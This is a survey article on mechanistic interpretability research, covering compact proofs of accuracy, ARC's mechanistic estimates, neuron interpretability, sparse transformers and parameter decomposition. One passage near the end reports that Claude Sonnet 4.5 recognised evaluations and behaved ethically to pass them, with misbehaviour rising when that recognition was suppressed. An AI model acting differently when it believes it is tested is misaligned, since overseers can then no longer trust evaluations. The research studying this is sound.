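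Researchers disagree about whether the restriction to linear maps excludes much. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a variable with a non-linear representation in a pre-trained language model, though some features need several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix that represents numbers as evidence of non-linear representation. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means, since a linear map can extract the cosine and sine of a number, although neither is proportional to the number itself.

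Pîslar and colleagues used linear maps, so the objection does not undermine their results, but it suggests two checks. They trained each map on 256,000 pairs drawn from only 1,000 inputs, so the map had probably been trained on nearly every input before the test. Keeping some numbers out of training would show whether the map works on new ones. Repeating the search on a network with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the map.

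### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Basing a proof on a summary makes it much harder to overstate how well the summary explains the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations of a network into proofs that its accuracy is at least some value. The proof can use whatever the researchers understand about the network, but it must assume the worst about everything else. If the explanation is good, a short proof can guarantee a high minimum accuracy.

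Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the numbers 40, 39, 38 and 20, the head gives about 73% of its attention to 40, 21% to 39 and 6% to 38, so 40 gets the highest score.

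Four of their 102 proof strategies show how the length of a proof affects its guarantee. Length is the number of arithmetic operations, and the values are averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷, or 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |
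| The same, with cruder estimates | 2²¹, or 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof uses no explanation and gives the exact accuracy. For the second, Gross and colleagues showed that a network that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. The third also relies on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. This lets the proof consider the worst case for a whole set of small numbers at once, but that worst case is much worse than what the network actually does.

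Gross and colleagues also found that, among networks with proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for those that followed the simplified description of attention more closely. Researchers can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this grades both accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced the explanation. But a poor guarantee may also mean that the researchers didn't find a good way to turn a sound explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues faced this difficulty with the coset account of group multiplication.

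A compact proof of how accurately Llama 3 8B adds numbers up to 300 would measure how much of the mechanism a researcher understands. The researcher could find the accuracy itself without a proof, by running all 90,601 sums. For tasks with too many inputs to run them all, a proof could also provide a guarantee that testing only some of them can't.

### Five hundred neurons as one integral

The networks in that study had no MLP layer, which is where most of the arithmetic heuristics are. Yip and colleagues extended the approach to an MLP layer, using a Pizza network that does addition modulo 59 and has 512 neurons. They had to explain how the neurons turn the midpoint of two numbers on a circle into a score for each answer.

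They found that each neuron responds most strongly at a certain angle φ and affects the output at the angle 2φ. Within each frequency, the angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The total over the neurons therefore approximates an integral over all angles:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn, and w is the angle between successive numbers. The left side describes what a neuron at angle φ contributes to candidate c, leaving out the Pizza's factor for the distance between a and b. The right side is the score the network needs. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve.

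This replaces hundreds of neurons with one formula at four frequencies, plus the statement that the angles are well spread. When Yip and colleagues tried every input, the sum over the neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved a limit on the error without trying the inputs, in time proportional to the number of neurons and possible answers. The proven limits were much weaker, from 48% to 70%, though any limit below 100% means the explanation has some value. The proof can't account for how errors from gaps and clusters among the angles partly cancel.

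The account held for many other networks, but not all. Of 151 networks with different starting weights, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and for 82% of those the measured errors were below 10%.

The formula also left out something important at first. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the main network's logits, but the Clock formula explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker response in most neurons at twice their main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

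−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the Pizza's score is zero, but this term favours the correct answer. When a and b are equal, the Pizza's score is at its largest and the term reduces it. The network's lead therefore depends less on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the doubled frequencies but thought they mattered little by the end of training.

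The integral works because the neurons at one frequency differ mainly in a single number, φ. Some arithmetic heuristics might form similar families. For example, neurons for results in the 250s and the 350s could share a formula in which only the position of the range varies. But a division neuron for results of 1, 2, 7 or 8 does not obviously fit such a family. A summary of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic might need several formulas and a list of exceptions, and its length would depend mostly on the number of exceptions.

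### Adding up contributions without a readable story

Exceptions are a particular problem in a proof, which has to allow for the worst case. Suppose the correct answer leads by 8 logits, and each of the 288 unlabelled neurons can change that lead by 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case they all reduce the lead, by a total of 28.8, so the proof can't guarantee that the correct answer stays ahead. If their effects are independent and as likely to help as to harm, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is only 0.1 × √288, or about 1.7.

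Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny networks. Simplifying each of four matrices caused only small errors, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, is developing such estimates. It presumes that quantities are independent unless it knows a reason why they are not. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example from number theory, the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC would start from 50% and use each result only for the number checked, because it presumes that the results carry no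 information about the other numbers. Each result therefore moves the estimate by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it does not rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. This matters most for rare failures. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, random sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare, since a researcher may never encounter one. By deriving an estimate from the weights, a researcher could in principle learn how a failure might happen before it appears in any test.

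In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo*, explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. The estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation, but the explanation doesn't have to be readable by a person. ARC conjectures that this accuracy is always achievable, given suitable advice about the network's structure. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents this conjecture, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle, as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

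A stricter standard, surprise accounting, counts in bits the unlikely facts about the weights that an explanation relies on. One network in *AlgZoo* has 10 parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. ARC's explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients and 22 for two near-exact equalities, for a total of 40. ARC considers this a full explanation because training plausibly needed about 40 bits of selection to find such a network.

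Networks soon become hard to understand as they grow. ARC believes that it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, which was enough for them to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one, and their small approximation errors grew as they moved on to more complex neurons. A partial explanation may therefore help researchers build a better network without fully explaining the original.

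ARC's latest results concern untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of a network with random weights when its inputs follow a normal distribution. For a single neuron that outputs max(0, z), where z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the exact average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40. Averaging over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. In a deeper network, the method uses the averages, spread and further measures of shape of each layer's activations to calculate the same quantities for the next layer, without running the network on any input.

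The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. In some cases, the method matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. It did even better on rare outcomes, estimating some probabilities to within 30% when they were 100 times too small for sampling with similar computation to detect. However, it often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers haven't optimised the code for the hardware.

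The method does not yet work on trained networks, because training creates dependence that the method assumes is absent. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one addition neuron is active for results from 240 to 270 and another for results from 250 to 300. Both are active whenever the result is between 250 and 270, so their contributions are far from independent. ARC hopes to handle such cases by following training and recording each new structure as advice for the estimator. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in this way.

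### Length, accuracy, coverage and effort

The methods measure accuracy in different ways, so the scores in the third column are not comparable between rows.

| Method | Length of the summary | Accuracy | Coverage | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families of neurons | A few types, plus at least one rule per labelled neuron | At least 60% overlap for each label | 91% of important neurons | People choose the types; a program sorts |
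| Grouped attribution graph | Usually a few dozen nodes or fewer | Depends on the graph and the grouping | One prompt | High by hand, lower with clustering |
| Combined causal models | A few algorithms and a list of inputs | Set by the researcher, from 80% to 100% | Up to 88% of inputs at 100% accuracy | People propose the algorithms |
| Compact proofs | 2 million operations or more | Guarantee of 70% for the short proof, 95% for a longer one | All inputs of a tiny network | Very high |
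| Integral for the MLP | One formula at four frequencies | Measured error of 3% to 5%, guaranteed limit of 48% to 70% | All inputs of a small network | Very high |
| Mechanistic estimates | A calculation, with no readable story | Better than sampling for the same number of operations | Wide networks with random weights | High to design, low to run |

Only the integral is short, accurate and valid for every input, and it required neurons that already followed a common pattern. The proofs and the mechanistic estimates have stricter standards than the other methods, but their results come from networks with at most one trained layer or with random weights. Sorting and grouping now work on language models, but researchers still have to establish how accurate the labels are.

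The best choice also depends on what the summary is for. To explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 to one question, a researcher can use a grouped graph and test it with interventions on that prompt. Finding out how often a model fails on untried inputs requires an estimate that covers all of them, even if no person can follow the calculation.

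## Is the untidiness in the model or in the way it is examined?

A long list of rules can shrink when a researcher describes the same neurons in different terms. Suppose a neuron in the network for addition modulo 113 is active for these values of a:

0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 49, 56, 57, 64, 65, 73, 81, 89, 97, 105

Someone who sorts neurons by rule might give one neuron two labels, "multiple of 8, up to 64" and "one more than a multiple of 8, from 49 to 105". A second neuron, active when the input is 0, 3, 13, 16, 26, 29, 42, 45, 55, 58, 68, 71, 84, 87, 97, 100 or 110, fits neither label. Yet both neurons are active when cos(2πka/113) is above 0.9, where a is the input and k is 14 for the first neuron and 35 for the second.

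These two neurons are invented, and real ones also depend on b. Plotted on a grid of a and b, the real neurons' activations form stripes and patches with different spacings, which look unrelated until someone writes them as sines and cosines. Most neurons in this network respond to a single frequency, so the neuron was a good enough unit of analysis and only the terms for describing it had to change. In other networks, the neuron may be the wrong unit.

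### More concepts than neurons

Many researchers stopped using individual neurons as their unit of analysis because a single neuron often responds to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in the image recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activation across several neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, its check gives 1 and the other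 two give −0.5, so a threshold at 0 identifies the right concept. If all three are present, their patterns cancel and every check gives 0. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

Anyone who studied these two neurons separately would find that each responds to several unrelated concepts, although the scheme as a whole is simple. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis similarly, as an ordinary network approximating a much larger, untangled network with few connections.

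Researchers have tried four main units.

| Unit | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One unit of an MLP layer, set by the architecture | May respond to unrelated inputs |
| Sparse feature | A direction learned by a separate model, with few active at a time | Only approximates the original network |
| Subspace | A group of directions that hold one quantity, such as a position on a circle | Researchers usually have to know which quantity to look for |
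| Weight component | A part of a weight matrix that reads one direction and writes another | Expensive to find |

Sparse features have another weakness, feature splitting. As the set of features grows, a broad feature tends to split into several narrow ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that in the extreme case each training example could have its own feature. So a large enough set of features could make one general mechanism look like a bag of heuristics. Partly for this reason, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that methods based on activations have not yet provided a canonical way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms.

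### Neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was mostly the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the InceptionV1 circuit that introduced the idea. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination.

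The essay also reports on versions of InceptionV1 that use later architectural improvements but have the same size and training data. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. The networks remained largely interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

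Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In many of the remaining odd cases, the neuron's function seems to have developed in steps. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

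The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata acknowledges both problems. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one topic or three depending on how strict the judge is.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the claim more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used these to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. In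 a harder test, the judge simulated strong activations token by token, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

A model can use many neurons even if removing its weak activations barely raises the loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models that are not mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

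The same post questions how far the result for experts applies to other neurons. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. If its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens by expert, but inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on the model Goodfire used.

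testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the choice of prompts, recalling that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. An average over ordinary text gives little weight to such cases. A neuron could have one job on nearly all of that text and another on a rare kind of prompt, and an audit might never find the second one.

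### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar conclusion by examining what neurons contribute to the output. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the John credited with one of the Gospels. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but in both cases it makes the output "John" more likely. This shared effect was missing from an automatic description of the neuron's inputs.

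Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret the neurons' output vectors, then tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They address three objections to neurons.

- Neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.
- Representations change from layer to layer. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
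- Facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changes to many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so what it writes is likely to look more uniform than its inputs. To predict a model's mistakes, a researcher who knows that a neuron writes "John" also needs to know which conditions activate it, and the list of conditions may still be long.

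Single neurons also seem to miss some of what a model represents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons compare better with learned features in circuit tracing, where Arora and colleagues found that a description of a model's computation using MLP neurons can be just as sparse.

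### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to prevent the untidiness during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

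The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python code equally well.

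The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens, and a later head compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model failed this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because it concerns inputs outside the original task.

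Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They also struggled to scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. They explained three circuits in detail, which they chose because the circuits seemed simple. Even in these sparse models, some concepts remained spread over several nodes.

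The results show that a network can do these tasks with a tidy mechanism, but an ordinary network, trained without the restriction, may do them differently. The shared failure on long lists suggests some similarity. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one, adding "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, then translating the change, sharply raised the ordinary model's probability of the other mark. The effect was weaker in the only other task they report. Since training had pushed the two models to correspond, the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary models trained alone have such circuits.

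*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Single weights are therefore useful units of analysis only when training makes them so.

### Splitting the weights of a finished model

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the weights of a model that someone has already trained. It rewrites each weight matrix W as a sum of pieces:

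W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

When the matrix receives a vector x, the first piece contributes (v₁·x)u₁, which is u₁ scaled by how far x points in the direction v₁. If x is perpendicular to v₁, the piece contributes nothing. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first version of the method, notes that singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, cannot do this.

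The pieces must add up to the original weights, and each should be as simple as possible. Each input should need only a few of them, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the search more practical, using a second network that learns to predict which pieces an input needs. The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues also searches for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage to the output.

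Requiring that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination helps detect pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all unneeded pieces together could miss them. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so under the stricter rule the input needs both. The rule also limits feature splitting, because narrow duplicates of one mechanism would interfere when the test switched several of them on together. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of sparse features in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

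The largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3 8B. Their main decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 are needed at each token. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that requires less computation because it recovers only the pieces that process a chosen set of data, such as a single task.

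In one case, several attention heads in the same layer attend strongly to recent tokens, so a researcher who studied heads, the usual units, would see the behavior as divided among them. Bushnaq and colleagues traced it to a simple mechanism, the interaction of two pieces that extend across the heads. When they removed this interaction, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong.

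The decomposition is still far from exact. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text. Keeping only the pieces marked as needed raises this to 2.94, a level the original reached after about 12% of its training. Removing unneeded pieces at random gives 2.84, which the original reached after about 27%. An increase of only 5% in loss can therefore undo much of what a model learned, so the 2.9% in Goodfire's experiment should be treated with caution, although the models are very different. The search for damaging combinations causes even larger errors. The difference between the original and altered predictions, measured by KL divergence, is 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness to such a search is not necessarily desirable.

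### Readable parts and a short whole

Understanding each part of a model is different from having a short description of the whole, though the two are easy to confuse. If each of the 10,000 pieces in the 67-million-parameter model had an accurate ten-word label, the labels would total 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. They would still leave out how the pieces interact, and there are about 50 million possible pairs. Gao and colleagues likewise consider it possible that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply, and if so, no choice of unit would make a simple description possible.

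The network for addition modulo 113 is the opposite case, since its neurons look puzzling one at a time but a short formula describes the whole network.

Evidence that neurons are clean therefore doesn't count against a bag of heuristics. A neuron that detects subtraction results between 150 and 180 has one main job, and a model could contain thousands of such neurons that share no common formula. Cammarata's findings make it somewhat more likely that the labels for arithmetic neurons describe something real. inneratom-ai's large neuron counts also don't establish whether a model uses one rule or many heuristics, because many neurons can follow one rule.

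A new unit makes a mechanism simpler only if it shortens the description, including the unit's own definition, without reducing accuracy. Sines and cosines pass this test for modular addition. Feucht and colleagues grouped 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by period. This is a partial success because the groups cover one layer and leave some sums unexplained.

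## Do methods developed on clean mechanisms work on messy ones?

Several methods all gave evidence that the modular addition network computes with sines and cosines, but each relied on some property of that network. Language models lack some of these properties, so the same methods often give weaker evidence about how language models compute.

### What each method assumes

Fourier analysis needs a complete list of inputs and a good guess about which waves to look for. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the numbers modulo 113 form a loop. Ordinary numbers don't form a loop, so when Kantamneni and Tegmark applied the transform to GPT-J's vectors for 360 consecutive numbers, they had to choose where to stop. The transform treats the last number as a neighbour of the first, so a quantity that grows steadily seems to drop back to its starting point.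 This pattern consists mostly of waves with long periods, so a peak at a long period may reflect only the size of the numbers. The choice of 360 also mattered, because the periods 2, 5 and 10 divide evenly into 360 but not into 361. For most other tasks, a language model has no finite list of inputs, and sines and cosines have no obvious counterpart.

Changing one component at a time works if each component's effect is visible on its own. In the small network, removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm, so single ablations identified all the frequencies that mattered. GPT-J spreads addition over more parts, and Kantamneni and Tegmark had to patch 11 of its 28 MLP layers together to get 95% of the effect of patching them all. Patching its roughly 459,000 neurons one by one would have taken too much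 computation, so they estimated each neuron's effect from gradients. These estimates can be wrong about the effect of removing a neuron entirely, for example if another component then compensates.

Ablation can show that a part of a network matters, but calling that part the mechanism also requires evidence that no other part does the same job. Nanda and colleagues had both kinds of evidence, because their network failed without the ten predicted directions and worked with only those ten. The evidence for the heuristics in Llama 3 8B is less complete. After Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one heuristic, the model still solved most of the problems that heuristic applies to.

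A circuit may also work for only one version of a task. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, gives the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task, but the group performed less well when the task's format changed slightly.

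Probes can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied additions of three-digit numbers in Gemma 2 2B (2024), which reads and writes one digit at a time. They trained probes on its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the first digit of the answer. The model got that digit wrong in about half of the 800 problems they selected. In the last few layers, some probes predicted the digit the model would write about 92% of the time, and others predicted the correct digit more than 90% of the time. A probe that only copied the model's answer would have found the correct digit about half the time. The activations therefore often contained information about the correct digit even when the model wrote a wrong one.

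The probes are unlikely to have done the whole addition themselves. Sun and colleagues found that at layer 5 of 26, probes could already read each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should have found the answer there too, but the probes for the answer succeeded only in much later layers. They may still have finished a calculation that the model had partly completed. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the answer.

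### Replacing neurons with formulas

A stricter test is to replace part of a network with the researcher's formula and see whether the network still works. Researchers have run a version of this test on both the small network and GPT-J.

| | Modular addition network | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons replaced | 433 of 512 | 4,587 of about 459,000 |
| What the formula predicts | The neuron's activation | The neuron's input |
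| Other neurons | Left as they were | Set to their averages |
| Result | Loss rose 3%, accuracy unchanged | About 75% of the performance with real inputs |

These results are not directly comparable because they use different measures, and because the small network kept its 79 other neurons, which could have made up for errors in the formulas. In GPT-J, the other neurons did not make up for errors in this way.

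Nanda and colleagues also ran a test closer to the one on GPT-J, in which they reduced every neuron's activation to the terms that the trigonometric identities predict. The loss fell by 77%, so the part of the activations that the formula left out was slightly harmful in the small network, whereas in GPT-J it was important. With their real inputs, the 4,587 GPT-J neurons were enough to complete about 80% of prompts, so keeping three quarters of that performance means completing about 60%.

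The overall score doesn't show why performance dropped. If every formula is slightly inaccurate, a better fit might be enough, but if some neurons follow rules that no combination of these waves can express, the account is incomplete.

### What carried over to language models

The idea that networks represent numbers on circles also works well for the language model Gemma 2 2B. A probe that placed the ten digits along a line failed at every layer. A probe that placed them on a circle did about as well as a small neural network with 512 hidden neurons, despite having far fewer parameters.

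Researchers could also locate roughly where the answer appears. In Gemma 2 2B, it appears in the later layers, much as in Llama 3 8B. The experiments that removed heuristics showed that targeted knockouts worked too.

The methods did not give a complete account of the messier mechanisms in language models. Nikankin and colleagues could not label 9% of the important neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. Neither group can claim that the mechanism they describe is the only one.

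*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse-engineering into decomposing a network into parts, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. Decomposition was fairly easy in the small network, but the paper points out that networks in general do not divide neatly into neurons, attention heads or layers, and that reconstructions from sparse features have large errors. Mistakes in decomposition also affect the later steps, because a researcher who divides the network in the wrong place can still describe the resulting parts accurately.

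### Why claims of absence suffer most

Researchers can show that GPT-J uses a helix to add by changing the helix and checking that the answer changes as predicted. They would have to rule out every other component, alone and in combination, on every relevant prompt to show that nothing else in the model contributes to the answer. Nanda and colleagues came close to this in the small network because they could test every input and remove everything outside the proposed mechanism.

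Sampling can easily miss a second mechanism that is rarely active. If the mechanism determines the answer on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of including such a prompt. Researchers could test all 90,601 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 300 in one fixed format, but the same sums can also appear in invoices, computer programs or stories, and there is no complete list of those contexts.

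The problem is more serious when researchers want to know why a model behaves well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This is good evidence that recognising the test was one reason for the good behaviour. There may be other reasons, and the intervention only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be higher than 8%.

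### What partial accounts can still do

The researchers who changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour had a very incomplete understanding of the model. They calculated the direction they used for this from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and more elaborate methods based on sparse features did no better.

Sun and colleagues likewise built an error detector without working out how Gemma 2 2B adds. One version predicts both the correct digit and the digit the model will write, then reports an error if they differ. Another is a small neural network trained directly to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most versions were right more than 90% of the time when applied to the model's last layers.

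The detectors also worked on word problems that required only addition, where the model wrote out each step as an equation. Without further training, they were right about 85% of the time. This suggests that the model represents numbers similarly in both settings.

Correcting the errors was harder. In a set of 685 steps, the detector flagged 200 as wrong, and 178 of them were. Sun and colleagues then added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model repeat the calculation. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. With a more forceful message, it corrected 16 errors and made one correct step wrong.

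In ordinary use, such a detector would raise many false alarms, because most answers are correct. Suppose a model gets 2% of its sums wrong, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 sums, it would flag 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 98 of the 980 correct ones, so about 84% of its warnings would be false. The detector could still help choose which answers to check by a slower method.

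A calculator would check addition much better. Internal signals are more useful for tasks where checking an answer takes a lot of work, though researchers would still need examples with known answers to train the detector. Sun and colleagues found consistent results for subtraction and for another model, Phi-3. They did not test multiplication or division, and most of their word problems had steps in a fixed format that made errors easier to detect.

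### The case against toy problems and small parts

Researchers who explained how networks do modular addition could find the relevant trigonometric identities in textbooks. But neural networks are most useful for tasks that nobody knows how to program, which have no textbook solution. Success on a task with a known solution is therefore weak evidence that researchers can find the right hypothesis for a harder one. If finding it takes experts months for a small network, the same approach may be too slow for a large one.

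In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team does not include toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 small among the settings it calls "robustly useful", and warns that researchers could end up studying quirks that do not occur in frontier models. Circular number representations are a counterexample, because a small network gave researchers a specific hypothesis about them that turned out to be partly true of language models. Small networks can also expose bad tests. For example, interventions on a network for group multiplication seemed to confirm an explanation that could not be true.

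Hendrycks and Hiscott object to starting from small parts at all. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that a paragraph could explain the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. If it could, they argue, a much simpler model should have been enough. Shorter explanations also tend to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

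The argument about size is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. A few formulas could explain addition even if nothing short explains the rest of the model. The point about rare cases does apply to addition, since unlabelled neurons may determine the answer to some sums.

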